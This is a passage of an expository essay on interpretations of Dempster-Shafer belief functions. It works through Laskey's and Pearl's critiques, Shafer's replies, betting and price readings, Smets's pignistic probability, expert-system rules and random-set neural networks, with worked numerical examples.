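The 2/3 arises because, as found earlier, Dempster conditioning keeps only the distributions that made the observed event most probable. Suppose our initial belief function records only the chances of the codes. The distributions that make BANANA most probable make it certain. Under the original codes, this requires the spy to see nothing decisive whenever code 1 is picked and "no attack" whenever code 2 is picked. The chance that she saw "no attack" is then 2/3. But her observations would depend on the code, which contradicts the assumption that the code is picked by chance, independently of what she sees.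 Using Dempster's rule here therefore amounts to assuming something we have not been told, just as in the jailer example it amounts to assuming that he names b whenever he can.

### "There is no P(A)"

Shafer does not seem to have replied to Laskey directly. Neither his 1992 reply to Pearl and other commentators nor his 2016 memoir cites her. But in the 1992 reply he rejects the premise that a prior is always available.

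Shafer's 90% for witnesses like Betty is a frequency as well as a degree of belief. But the earlier witnesses talked about other things, never about a tree falling on his car. Shafer calls the link between Betty's reliability and the tree transitory, because it holds only on this occasion. He can therefore estimate from experience how often such witnesses are reliable, but not how often trees fall or how often a report of a fallen tree is true.

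He thinks most useful applications of the theory are like this. One might judge a handshake, a well-kept financial ledger or a vivid memory by comparing it with earlier evidence that deserved the same trust but concerned different questions. In the coded message example, too, the sender chooses what to say "arbitrarily but honestly" and will be talking about something else next time, so there is no stable frequency with which she means one thing or another.

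The theorem about bounds still gives a set of distributions in which "a tree fell" has a probability of at least 0.9. Shafer considers two ways of interpreting this set and rejects both. First, we could imagine many witnesses like Betty all reporting a tree on his car, with the report true at various rates above 0.9, but Shafer says this story has nothing to do with the evidence he used. Second, we could follow Levi and treat the distributions as opinions we are undecided between. Without a connection to frequencies, Shafer sees no reason why such opinions should add up as probabilities do. He concludes that the set is "a purely mathematical construct, with no conceptual significance".

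Shafer's best-known statement of the point is in a discussion of Enrique Ruspini's model, which assigns probabilities to the tree and to the testimony as well as to the witness. He objects that no reference class, evidence or repeatable experiment supports the added probabilities. For this reason he says "There is no P(A)" and does not want to call Bel(A) a lower bound on it.

Shafer accepts that some probabilities are not frequencies. In *Constructive Probability*, he allows a Bayesian to say that P(A) is 0.3 if the evidence supports A about as well as knowing that a chance device produces A 30% of the time. Someone might build a convincing probability for the tree this way. But Shafer claims that the attempt sometimes fails, and that when it does, there is no unknown probability for the belief to bound.

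### Whether a prior is always available

Laskey assumes that a prior is available "in principle". She concedes that a coherent Bayesian must be prepared to give every event a probability, even where doing so makes no sense. The traditional argument for this requirement comes from Bruno de Finetti. He defines a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket on it, and argues that prices which break the rules of probability expose them to a sure loss. Shafer asks why anyone must have a single price for buying and selling. A person may ask more than they would pay, or refuse to bet with people who know more than they do.

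Shafer gives a more practical reason in *Two Theories of Probability*, where he works out which of two old sections of his house in Kansas was built first, the one with an oak floor or the one with a concrete floor. His evidence includes stubs of rafters in the attic, a weak footing under the oak floor, and an elderly neighbour's hesitant memory that the building was once the office of a small gravel quarry. It occurred to Shafer only while he was looking around that the wall between the sections might stand on its own foundation. He therefore had no prior that covered this possibility, let alone the neighbour's story, and he argues that people usually cannot anticipate their evidence. A Bayesian who assigns the "prior" after seeing the evidence is constructing an argument, just as Shafer is, and cannot claim to have simply updated a pre-existing distribution.

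This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that we already have priors in our heads. It is weaker against a Bayesian who constructs them, because Shafer constructs his own numbers too. He gives a degree of belief of 0.98 to his impression that the wall rests on the concrete floor. He could say that at least 98% of "such perceptions" are right, but he calls this a "strained metaphor" and admits that the number is simply a judgement. A Bayesian may ask why she cannot likewise judge, without a frequency, how likely the neighbour was to tell that story. Shafer can answer only that some judgements have better support than others, and that he would rather leave out the poor ones. That policy is reasonable, but it does not show that the missing probabilities cannot exist.

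The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Shafer accepts that if we had evidence for all the probabilities, we would have little reason to prefer the belief in A to the probability of A. He also makes Laskey's point about the codes when he asks how he could ignore the probability of a falling tree, once it is in the model, in assessing Betty's reliability given what she said.

Suppose a tree falls on the car with probability 0.01, and a reliable witness says so if and only if it happens. Whether Betty's statement changes the chance that she is reliable depends on how often an unreliable witness would say the same thing. In the table, an unreliable witness's statement is assumed to be independent of whether a tree fell.

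| How often an unreliable witness says a tree fell | Chance that Betty is reliable, given what she said | Probability that a tree fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.901 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.48 |

In the top row, reliable and unreliable witnesses are equally likely to report a fallen tree, so the report is no evidence about Betty's reliability and 0.9 is a correct lower bound. In the bottom row, unreliable witnesses often invent fallen trees, so the belief of 0.9 is nearly twice the probability that a tree fell. The condition in the top row plays the same role as a = 1 in the spy's case, but it is easier to accept here, at least for a witness whose mistakes follow no pattern.

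### Betting on the codes

Laskey also asked for an argument connecting Shafer's theory to its examples. Axioms do this for the Bayesian theory, she said, whereas Shafer relied on the intuition that his degrees of belief look reasonable. Shafer (2010) gives such an argument in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, again without citing her.

Shafer borrows a principle from the mathematician Jean André Ville. Probabilities are good if nobody can multiply the money they risk by a large factor by betting against them in a long series of similar cases. Suppose the chances of the codes pass this test before the message arrives. To transfer them to the question about the attack, we must judge that they still pass it after we learn how the codes are linked to the answers. Shafer calls this a judgement of irrelevance. If it is correct, it is safe to buy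 a ticket on "no attack" at 2/3, because that ticket pays whenever a ticket on code 2 would pay.

Laskey's algebra can be used to test this judgement. With the original codes and a = 1/4, someone who knows the prior odds can win heavily by putting half their money on code 1 at the official price of 1/3 after each BANANA. Their money doubles if the spy used code 1 and halves if she used code 2. She used code 1 for two-thirds of these messages, so 30 of them will typically bring 20 doublings and 10 halvings, which multiplies the bettor's money by 1,024.

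A bettor who does not know a has no such strategy at the start. Code 1 is underpriced if a is below 1 and overpriced if a is above 1, so they can't tell whether to buy or sell. If the same spy kept sending messages from the same camp, the bettor could learn from the results whether a is above or below 1. But in Shafer's story, the next message is about something else, so what the bettor learned about a would not apply. Shafer's judgement of irrelevance is therefore defensible in the original example if we know nothing about how often the spy returns with a definite "no". *Constructive Probability* makes a similar condition explicit when it assumes that the coded message is our only evidence.

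With the changed code, the judgement fails even for someone who knows nothing about a. A ticket on code 1 still costs 1/3, but after BANANA it is worth more than that whatever a is, so anyone who understands the two codes knows to buy it. The average profit is 2 ÷ (9a + 3), which is 1/6 if a is 1.

The second example may not be a fair test of the theory. Laskey notes that it differs from Shafer's examples because BANANA has no unique meaning in the changed code 1. Shafer's 1992 version of the story supposes, "for simplicity", that decoding with any code yields one definite set of answers, so on a strict reading the example violates that assumption. Laskey argues that the double use of BANANA should not matter, because the message bears on the attack through the code just as it did before.

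The betting test suggests that it does matter. When each code gives the message one meaning, the message can be evidence for one code over another only if we have opinions about what the sender was likely to mean, so a person without such opinions has no reason to revise the chances. When one code gives the message a wider range of meanings that includes everything it means in the other, the message is evidence for that code even without such opinions. The second example is therefore no counterexample to the theory as Shafer later stated it, since he says that judgements of irrelevance can be "clearly wrong". But it does show that the chances of the codes and the compatibility relation, which are all that the definition of a belief function mentions, are not enough to justify a degree of belief. We also need a judgement of irrelevance, which the formula does not supply, and two situations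 with the same masses can differ in whether that judgement holds.

The first example avoids this problem because its codes have unique meanings and its chances are known. It refutes the claim that Bel(A) is always a lower bound on the probability of A given the evidence. Shafer never made that claim, so he could not object. He could only deny that a and r exist in a particular case, and they plainly do exist in some cases, such as when a spy has a long record.

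### The frequency that belief does bound

Suppose we read every message as if it were in code 2. BANANA then means "no attack", and CHERRY means that the spy saw nothing decisive, so we conclude nothing. Our conclusion is true whenever she used code 2, so it is still true on at least two-thirds of all missions, whatever a and r are. In the 750 missions above, we would be right after 140 of the 300 BANANA messages and make no mistakes after the 450 CHERRY messages. Our conclusion would therefore be true on 590 of the 750 missions, or about 79%.

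The same holds for Betty. Someone who believes every witness of her kind will be right at least 90% of the time across all the subjects the witnesses talk about, but may be right less often when the report is of a tree on a car. Confidence intervals in statistics offer a similar guarantee. A 90% interval comes from a method that succeeds in 90% of its uses, but a particular set of data may give reason to think it has failed this time.

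Laskey therefore asks how often there is no attack among the missions that produce BANANA, while Shafer's 2/3 describes the codes across all missions. If we know nothing that distinguishes BANANA from other messages, the overall rate may be the only frequency we have, and we can reasonably use it to measure how strongly the message supports "no attack". But if we know that the spy seldom sees anything definite, or that code 1 uses BANANA for two different observations, we have a reason to treat the BANANA missions separately, and the overall rate is no longer a lower bound on the probability of no attack.

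## Other meanings proposed for the numbers

If 2/3 is not a lower bound on the probability of no attack, it may measure something else. Some authors interpret the numbers as probabilities that a proof exists, some interpret them without using probability, and others treat them as prices.

### The chance of a proof

Pearl defines belief as a "probability of provability". He assigns probabilities to several logical theories, each a list of axioms that might describe the situation. The belief in A is the total probability of the theories from which A follows. In Betty's case, one theory, with probability 0.9, includes the axiom that she is reliable. Together with her statement, this axiom proves that a tree fell, so belief in that is 0.9. Neither theory proves that the tree missed the car, so belief in that is 0.

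Pearl then asks why anyone should want this number instead of the chance that A is true. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that nothing else could explain the failure. If she replaced only components with a high belief of being faulty, she might leave in place one that is very probably faulty but not provably so.

In his 1988 book, he did give an example where the question makes sense, and he repeated it in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), a message to other researchers. In the example, a school is drawing up a timetable, and a teacher says there is an 80% chance that a medical problem will keep her from teaching on certain days. Her colleagues want to know what they may be forced to teach.

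In a small version, Ann and Ben must each take one of two evening classes, on Monday and Tuesday, and Ann has an 80% chance of being unable to teach on Mondays. If she can't, Ben must take Monday; otherwise, either timetable will work. "Ben teaches on Monday" therefore has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. Ben will avoid Monday if he can, so the number he needs is 0.8, the probability that he has no alternative. Nobody will pick a timetable at random, so he has no reason to divide the other 0.2 equally between the two timetables, which would give 0.9.

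Laskey's objection does not apply here. The spy's message was evidence about which code she had used, but the school has not yet chosen a timetable, so there is nothing from which to learn about Ann's health.

A second constraint makes the case less favourable. Suppose Ben has a 50% chance, independent of Ann's, of being unable to teach on Mondays. With probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, neither can teach that day and no timetable works. Dempster's rule discards this possibility and rescales the rest, so the belief that Ben must teach on Monday becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. A head teacher planning the term should not rely on this figure, because it leaves out the 40% chance that the Monday class won't run.

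If we ask at the end of term, knowing only that both classes ran, how likely it is that Ben had no choice about Mondays, the answer is 0.67. Pearl found that the theory computes exactly what is needed only for backward-looking questions like this one. People making plans may care about necessity, but they can't assume that the constraints are consistent. They can assume this when diagnosing a fault, but then they seldom care about necessity.

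Courts may be another exception. In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, Philippe Smets (2013) describes Ekelöf's theory of legal evidence. Its supporters think a court should care more about whether the alleged event produced the evidence than about whether the event happened. A witness who invents a story that turns out to be true has not proved it. Smets adds that this theory agrees with Dempster's model in some cases but not all.

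Shafer objects that 90% of the time a witness like Betty proves whatever she says, which is a different proposition on each occasion. "The evidence proves that a tree fell on my car" does not happen 90% of the time, because most witnesses will talk about something else. Shafer thinks that Pearl's wording makes the link between evidence and conclusion seem permanent. That link is permanent for the rules of a timetable, which is partly why Pearl's example works so well, but not for a witness's statement.

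### Proof and truth in one model

In *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning*, Ruspini (1986) used epistemic logic, which distinguishes what is true from what someone knows. His model assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of a situation, including both the facts and what the person knows about them. The belief in A is the probability that the person knows A.

If belief in A is read as the probability that a person knows A, it is a lower bound on the probability of A. Nobody can know something false, so A is true in every description in which the person knows A. Likewise, the probability of knowing not-A can't exceed the probability of not-A, which makes plausibility an upper bound on the probability of A. Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) concluded in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* that classical probability is enough to explain the theory.

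In Ruspini's model, the belief that a tree fell is the probability that Betty is reliable, given what she said. In the earlier example, where a tree falls on the car with probability 0.01 and unreliable witnesses report one 10% of the time, the belief is 0.47. The probability that a tree fell is 0.48, so 0.47 is a correct lower bound, whereas Shafer's 0.9 would be too high. Ruspini's model therefore avoids Laskey's objection, but it makes Pearl's question harder to answer, because anyone with the figures to calculate 0.47 could calculate 0.48 instead.

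Ruspini and his colleagues reply with a story about a statistician who records how often the evidence proves a proposition but not how often the proposition is true. Shafer calls this statistician "quirky", but such records could easily exist. An insurer that investigates suspicious claims might prove that 30% are fraudulent and 50% are genuine, and never resolve the other 20%. If the next claim is like the earlier ones, "fraudulent" has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.5. These numbers are bounds on the proportion of claims that are actually fraudulent.

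Nobody has such records for Betty, so Shafer calls the model's probabilities for the tree and for her statement fictional. The results depend heavily on them. If unreliable witnesses reported a fallen tree half the time instead of 10%, the belief would drop from 0.47 to 0.15. If we leave both added figures unspecified, the belief could be anything from 0 to 1. Shafer has evidence only for the 0.9, and he fears that with so many invented probabilities, "speculation about them swamps what little evidence we have". Ruspini's model therefore suits the insurer, but it can't give a useful bound from Betty's testimony without information that Shafer lacks.

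### Belief without probability

Smets removes the connection to probability. In his transferable belief model, the masses are parts of a fixed amount of belief. If a person learns that some answers are impossible, each part moves to the answers that remain in its set, as in Dempster conditioning.

Belief is then a single number, not one end of an interval. Smets doesn't assume that there is a probability distribution over the answers, and he points out that assuming one would add information. He thinks people who do accept such a distribution should use upper and lower probabilities. If they use Dempster conditioning, they must explain why they prefer it to envelope conditioning.

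He illustrates this with an army camp that has three posts and needs one guard. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random. The first always goes to post 1 or 2, the second may go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. Before the draw, each writes down where he will go if picked. The sets {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1} each have mass 1/3. If an attacker learns that nobody is at post 2, the first set shrinks to {1} and the second to {1, 3}, so the belief that the guard is at post 1 is 2/3.

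The attacker could learn this in two ways. If post 2 is closed and the soldiers know it, they will choose other posts, and the officer's draw is unaffected. The guard is then at post 1 whenever the officer picks the first or third soldier, so 2/3 is a correct lower bound. But if the attacker looks at post 2 and finds it empty, that is evidence about who the officer picked. For example, if the first soldier had chosen post 2 and the second post 3, the empty post rules out the first soldier, and the chance that the guard is at post 1 is only 1/2.

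Smets gives 2/3 in both cases. He knows that a critic would want to revise the officer's chances in the second case, as Laskey revised the chances of the codes. He answers that we have no probabilities for what the soldiers wrote, so we cannot revise the chances. This answer is less convincing here than in Betty's case, because the soldiers have habits and the camp could post guards every night. There could well be a frequency with which each soldier chooses each post, even if the attacker does not know it.

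When a decision is due, Smets converts the masses into an ordinary probability distribution, which he calls pignistic, from the Latin for a bet. It divides the mass on each set equally among its members:

BetP(x) = the sum of m(A) ÷ |A| over all sets A that contain x

where |A| is the number of answers in A. In an example from Denœux's lecture slides, *Theory of belief functions*, the suspects in a murder are Peter, John and Mary. A witness who is drunk 20% of the time saw the murderer leave in the dark and can say only that it was a man. The masses are 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on all three.

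| Suspect | Belief | Plausibility | Betting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0 | 1 | 0.8/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.467 |
| John | 0 | 1 | 0.8/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.467 |
| Mary | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067 |

The betting probabilities depend on whether we update the masses before or after converting them. Suppose Peter has a perfect alibi. If we update the masses first, the 0.8 moves to John and the 0.2 to {John, Mary}, which gives John a betting probability of 0.9. If we convert the masses first and then condition, John gets 0.467 ÷ 0.533 = 0.875. In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, Smets (2013) recommends updating first, and he keeps belief functions for this reason even though decisions rest on probabilities. The model suits someone who gathers evidence for a long time before having to act, because it divides the masses only at the end.

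He also argues for dividing them equally. Suppose a random device will choose which of two belief functions applies to a bet. We can convert each one to betting probabilities and then average the results, or average the belief functions and then convert. Smets requires both methods to give the same answer. He also requires the conversion to treat all possible answers alike and to leave ordinary probabilities unchanged. Only the formula above satisfies these requirements and his other axioms.

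However, the formula depends on how finely we divide the answers, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* points out. If we replace "John" with "John, using a knife" and "John, using a rope", John's betting probability rises from 0.467 to 0.633 and Peter's falls to 0.317, even though the witness's evidence and all the beliefs and plausibilities for the three suspects stay the same. Smets answers that we must choose a "betting frame" before we convert. That makes the calculation definite, but leaves the choice of frame open. Uniform distributions also depend on how we divide the answers, which was one of the reasons for representing ignorance by a belief function.

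*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) raises another objection, that the formula has no parameter for a person's attitude to ambiguity. It values a ticket on Peter's guilt, which has belief 0 and plausibility 1, the same as a ticket with a known 46.7% chance of winning. A cautious person may reasonably want to pay less for the first ticket.

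One reason to use probabilities for decisions is to avoid a sure loss, but Smets's method guarantees this only for bets made at the same time. Bets made before and after new information can expose a bettor to a loss with no chance of a gain. Suppose a bettor will learn whether Peter is guilty. At the original betting probabilities, she sells a $100 ticket on John for $46.67 and uses the money to buy 0.875 of a $100 ticket on "not Peter". If Peter is guilty, both tickets are worthless and she breaks even. If he is innocent, her ticket pays $87.50, but buying back the ticket on John at the new probability costs $90, so she loses $2.50.

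Shafer agrees that the mathematics can stand without probability, but he thinks that using it requires examples to compare real evidence with. Otherwise it is hard to say why a piece of evidence supports a belief of 0.8 rather than 0.6. Smets sometimes sets beliefs equal to known frequencies, which provides a scale. But he does not use such examples to justify the rules, and Shafer says that Smets does not justify the rescaling in Dempster's rule. Shafer also rejects the conversion to betting probabilities, because he thinks people who use it pretend to have evidence they lack in order to make decisions look tidier.

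### Belief as a price

Walley's theory gives lower probabilities a meaning that does not require an unknown true probability. The lower probability of A is the highest price a person will pay for a ticket worth 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. The upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell one. On this reading, Betty's testimony might lead someone to pay up to 0.9 for a ticket on "a tree fell" but to sell one only for 1.

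Martin (2022) notes in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* that belief functions satisfy Walley's requirements. But so do many price lists that are not belief functions. Shafer also finds the reading incomplete as a theory of evidence, because it doesn't explain what evidence the prices are based on or how to combine bodies of evidence.

In 1981, Shafer knew of no betting scheme that would single out belief functions. Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, found one by adding a requirement to the avoidance of sure loss. They consider what a ticket guarantees to someone who knows only that the answer is in some set S. A ticket on A is a sure winner for that person if S lies entirely inside A. Prices form a belief function if and only if they meet two conditions:

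- A ticket on the whole frame costs 1.
- Take any two lists of tickets. If the first list has at least as many sure winners as the second for every non-empty set S, then the prices in the first list add up to at least as much as those in the second.

Kerkvliet and Meester (2018), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, give an example that fails the second condition. We can describe it with two boxes, one containing the numbers 1 and 2 and the other containing 1, 2, 3 and 4. Someone draws a number at random from one of the boxes, but we don't know which box. The first list has tickets on {2, 3, 4} and {2}, and the second has tickets on {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

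| What a person knows about the number | Sure winners in the first list | Sure winners in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| It is 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It is 3 | 1 | 1 |
| It is 4 | 1 | 1 |
| It is 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| It is 2 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| It is 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 |
| It is 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 |
| It may be 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first list never has fewer sure winners than the second, so its tickets should cost at least as much in total. But if we price each ticket at its lowest probability, the first list costs 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the second costs 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Walley's theory allows these prices, but no belief function gives them.

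Every belief function meets the condition because the total price of a list is the weighted average of its number of sure winners in each row, with the masses as weights. A list with at least as many sure winners in every row therefore can't cost less. Conversely, prices that meet the condition form a belief function because each inequality that defines one compares the prices of two lists of tickets. For two events, the inequality compares a ticket on "A or B" plus a ticket on "A and B" with a ticket on A plus a ticket on B.

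Longer lists are necessary. In the earlier example of three events that each have a probability of at most 0.5, the prices satisfy the inequality for every two events. But a ticket on the whole frame and one on each single event cost 1 in total, while tickets on the three pairs cost 1.5, even though the first list always has at least as many sure winners as the second. The 2015 proof mistakenly treats the inequality for two events as sufficient, which is the same error as in Kyburg's Theorem 2. The 2018 proof derives the inequality for every number of events.

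The 2018 paper also extends the condition to bets with any payoffs by replacing the number of sure winners with the worst payoff in S. The highest buying price of a bet must then be its lowest expected value over the largest credal set with the given bounds. This price does not depend on anything else the person knows. In Black's mixture of fair and two-headed coins, the person would have to be paid 0.45 to accept the reversed bet, although that bet makes money on average.

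Kerkvliet and Meester think it rational to pay more in total for tickets that guarantee more, but they acknowledge that anything beyond avoiding guaranteed losses is debatable. The boxes show why, since the two lists pay the same amount whatever number comes up, and each list as a whole has an expected value of 1 with either box. The separate prices in the first list add up to less than 1 only because {2, 3, 4} and {2} have their lowest probabilities with different boxes. Someone who sets prices this way avoids a sure loss and makes good use of what they know. The extra condition is more natural for someone whose evidence shows only that the answer lies in some set.

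The price reading works well in their example of a dishonest croupier. A croupier flips a fair coin and, with probability 0.2, gets the chance to change the result. We know nothing about how he will use that chance. Heads and tails each have mass 0.4, and the set containing both has mass 0.2, so one would buy a ticket on heads for up to 0.4 and sell one for at least 0.6. The croupier can't push the long-run share of heads below 40%, even if his choices follow no probability distribution.

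Kerkvliet and Meester prove more generally that, over many independent repetitions, belief in A is the highest lower limit we can put on how often A will occur, given the masses. This recovers part of the interval reading for the croupier, but they acknowledge that such repetitions often make little sense in legal cases.

Even so, they do not accept that one distribution in the credal set is the true one. Their rule for learning that B has occurred has the same formula as Dempster conditioning, so it discards every distribution that gave B less than the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. If one distribution were the true one, the occurrence of B alone would not justify discarding it. They therefore read belief and plausibility as the ends of an interval from a buying price to a selling price, instead of as bounds on a true probability.

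Their argument for these prices covers only bets made at one time, so it doesn't apply to the onlooker in the prisoners' puzzle, who trades both before and after the jailer speaks. In their 2018 paper, Kerkvliet and Meester leave conditional belief for later work and say that the right method depends on what the person knows. They also reject Dempster's rule for combining evidence, because they think it confuses independent evidence with independent events. Shafer, however, has his own betting interpretation, which concerns whether a bettor can multiply their money over many similar cases. He offers it as support for Dempster's rule, provided that we can judge the remaining information irrelevant to the bets.

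## What the choice of reading changes in a reasoning system

A program that uses degrees of belief has to store, revise and act on them, so its builder must settle questions that theorists can leave open. Black and Laskey had such builders in mind. They presented their 1987 papers at a workshop on uncertainty in artificial intelligence and wrote a joint paper on expert systems the next year.

Expert systems of the time stored knowledge as rules of the form "if A, then B". Black and Laskey (1988), in *Hierarchical Evidence and Belief Functions*, say builders liked rules because each one is a separate piece of knowledge and because people seem to find it natural to write down what they know in this form. The first systems handled rules purely symbolically, but applications soon needed degrees of certainty. MYCIN, a medical system from Stanford, attached a "certainty factor" to each rule and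 combined the factors by ad hoc formulas. J. B. Adams later showed that the formulas agree with probability theory under certain independence assumptions, which Black and Laskey thought were not very plausible.

Black reports that many builders still resisted full probability models because they thought the models required too much computation and represented uncertainty poorly. Such a model also needs numbers that experts often do not have. With belief functions, as Thomas Strat put it in a remark Pearl quotes, "one need not estimate any probabilities that are not readily available". The gap between belief and plausibility could represent whatever the expert had left out.

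### Two rules and an unknown condition

Pearl tests this promise on two rules:

- If A, then B, with strength 0.9.
- If not A, then B, with strength 0.7.

Suppose we know nothing about A. If the strengths are conditional probabilities and A has probability a, then B has probability 0.9a + 0.7(1 − a), which is between 0.7 and 0.9 for any a.

Builders of systems based on belief functions usually turned "if A, then B" into the material implication "either A is false or B is true" instead. They gave this statement a mass equal to the rule's strength and put the remaining mass on the whole frame. Dempster's rule then combines the two rules as follows.

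| First rule | Second rule | Product | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 0.63 | B is true |
| holds | no information | 0.27 | anything except A without B |
| no information | holds | 0.07 | anything except neither A nor B |
| no information | no information | 0.03 | anything |

Only the first case guarantees B, so belief in B is 0.63, lower than the strength of either rule.

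The lower bound of 0.63 is correct but too loose, because a material implication contains less information than a conditional probability. The implication limits how often A happens without B, here to 10% of the time. The resulting credal set includes a distribution in which A and B happen together 63% of the time, A alone 7%, and neither 30%. In that distribution B never happens without A, which contradicts the second rule.

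The choice of reading matters even more once the program learns that A is true. Dempster conditioning then gives B a belief of 0.9, as the first rule was meant to do. Envelope conditioning, applied to the distributions that give A a positive probability, allows B any probability from 0 to 1. In one of those distributions, A happens 10% of the time and never with B, which respects the 10% limit. So if a builder updated these masses as the interval reading requires, the rule would not constrain the probability of B once A was known.

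The low belief can also change what the program does. Suppose it orders a medical test whenever belief in B reaches 0.65. It will order the test if it learns that A is true or that A is false, but not while A is unknown. This violates Pearl's sandwich principle, as Dempster conditioning did in the prisoners' puzzle.

More detailed knowledge makes the problem worse. Pearl imagines a database with ratings of how firmly members of different religions avoid pork, 0.7 for Jews and 0.9 for Muslims. If we know only that Joe belongs to one of these groups, the belief that he avoids pork is again 0.63. Pearl then replaces the 0.7 with separate ratings of 0.999, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for four Jewish groups. Belief falls to 0.0575, the product of all five ratings, even though the lowest of them is 0.2.

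Material implications also form unintended chains. Suppose "if the sprinkler was on, the ground is wet" has strength 0.9, and "if the ground is wet, it rained" has strength 0.8. Learning that the sprinkler was on then gives a belief of 0.72 that it rained. Laskey and colleagues added special provisions to one system to stop such chains, and Matthew Ginsberg proposed extra rules to make specific knowledge override general knowledge. Pearl objected that builders could not tell in advance when they would need these repairs. He allowed that material implications are safe when the builder has a complete probability model in the form of a causal network, because encoding all its conditional probabilities this way and combining them gives back the original model. Builders had turned to belief functions, however, because their models were incomplete.

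### Three answers from the same rules

Black and Laskey trace the low belief to an assumption about how the rules relate to each other. Their example concerns whether their company will pay for a trip to a workshop. Their belief that the company will pay is 0.8 if the workshop accepts their paper and 0.5 if it rejects it, with the rest uncommitted in both cases. Their belief is 0.3 in acceptance and 0.2 in rejection, with 0.5 uncommitted.

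With ordinary probabilities, the two conditional distributions and the probability of acceptance would determine everything. With belief functions, they do not. Acceptance has a 0.8 chance of proving that the company will pay, and rejection has a 0.5 chance, but we also need the chance that both would prove it. Call this chance q. Then

Bel(company pays) = (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) + 0.5q = 0.34 + 0.5q

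The last term covers the case where we don't know whether the workshop accepted the paper. We can then be sure of payment only if each outcome would prove it. Black and Laskey compare three values of q.

| Assumption about the two links | q | Belief that the company pays | Belief if nothing is known about acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to hold together (consonant extension) | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
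| They hold independently (conditional embedding) | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| One tends to hold when the other fails (dissonant extension) | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The conditional beliefs and the beliefs about acceptance are the same under all three assumptions. But a program that books the trip when belief exceeds 0.5 would book it under the first two assumptions but not the third.

The interval reading leaves no choice of extension. If payment has a probability of at least 0.8 after acceptance and at least 0.5 after rejection, and acceptance has a probability of at least 0.3, then the lowest probability of payment is (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.59. The consonant extension gives the same value. Black and Laskey note this match but warn against interpreting belief functions as interval probabilities, citing their own 1987 papers.

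They still prefer the consonant extension here, for a reason close to Pearl's. If belief in payment is at least 0.5 whatever the workshop decides, it should be at least 0.5 before the decision. For Pearl's two rules, belief in B is 0.7, 0.63 and 0.6 under the three assumptions. The consonant extension therefore answers his objection to that example, but it does not address unwanted chains.

However, the method works only if each conditional belief function is consonant, which means that its masses lie on nested sets, such as {pays} and {pays, does not pay}. Conditional embedding works for any conditional belief functions, but assumes that they are independent. Black and Laskey were not sure what it means for links from acceptance and from rejection to be "independent" or "valid together", since acceptance and rejection cannot both happen. They thought experts would need canonical examples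 for the links between propositions as well as for the propositions themselves.

### The cost of weights on sets

An expert could avoid these assumptions by specifying the joint belief function directly, but this takes more numbers, as Kyburg's count for three yes-or-no propositions showed. In general, a frame with n answers has up to 2ⁿ − 2 free masses, compared with n − 1 free probabilities. For this reason, Black called the theory "computationally exponentially worse off" than traditional probability.

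Restricting which sets may have mass removes most of the cost.

| Where the mass may go | Free numbers | With 10 answers | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| single answers (ordinary probability) | n − 1 | 9 | any way to leave belief uncommitted |
| nested sets (consonant) | n − 1 | 9 | belief in two incompatible propositions at once |
| single answers and the frame | n | 10 | mass on intermediate sets, such as {flu, cold} |
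| single answers, the frame and K chosen sets | n + K | 30 if K = 20 | mass on any other set |
| any non-empty set | 2ⁿ − 2 | 1,022 | nothing |

Combining evidence also takes less computation when masses lie only on single answers and the frame. With ten answers, combining two such mass functions requires at most 121 multiplications, while two general ones can require more than a million. Dempster's rule preserves this restricted form because the intersection of any two of these sets is a single answer, the frame or empty. It does not always preserve consonance. Betty's and Sally's testimonies are each consonant, but combining them gives belief in both "fell" and "did not fall".

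### Neural networks that output belief functions

Current systems use these restricted forms. In *Random-Set Neural Networks* (2023), Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues train image classifiers to output beliefs in sets of classes. With 100 classes, a belief for every set would require 2¹⁰⁰ outputs, so they use 300, one for each class and one for each of 200 larger sets. They choose the larger sets before training by finding which classes overlap most in the features of an existing network.

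The paper interprets the beliefs as the lower bounds of a credal set, whose width represents the network's uncertainty due to limited training data. An appendix also describes belief as the highest price one would pay for a bet. Each image gets its own belief function, so the classifier needs neither Dempster nor envelope conditioning. It converts the masses to betting probabilities and chooses the class with the highest one.

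For a photograph of a cat, the training target is 1 for every set that includes "cat" and 0 for every other set. The training loss, binary cross-entropy, is lowest on average when each output equals the true probability that the class is in that set. These probabilities obey the ordinary addition rule, so a perfectly trained network would produce intervals of zero width. Extra terms in the loss discourage negative masses and totals above 1. But the loss penalises beliefs that are too high as well as those that are too low, so nothing in it specifically makes the outputs lower bounds when data are scarce.

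On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier is 93.5% accurate, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary network and 92.7% for an ensemble of five. Its intervals widen on unfamiliar images, from an average width of 0.007 on CIFAR-10 to 0.26 on photographs of house numbers and 0.59 on photographs of scenery and buildings.

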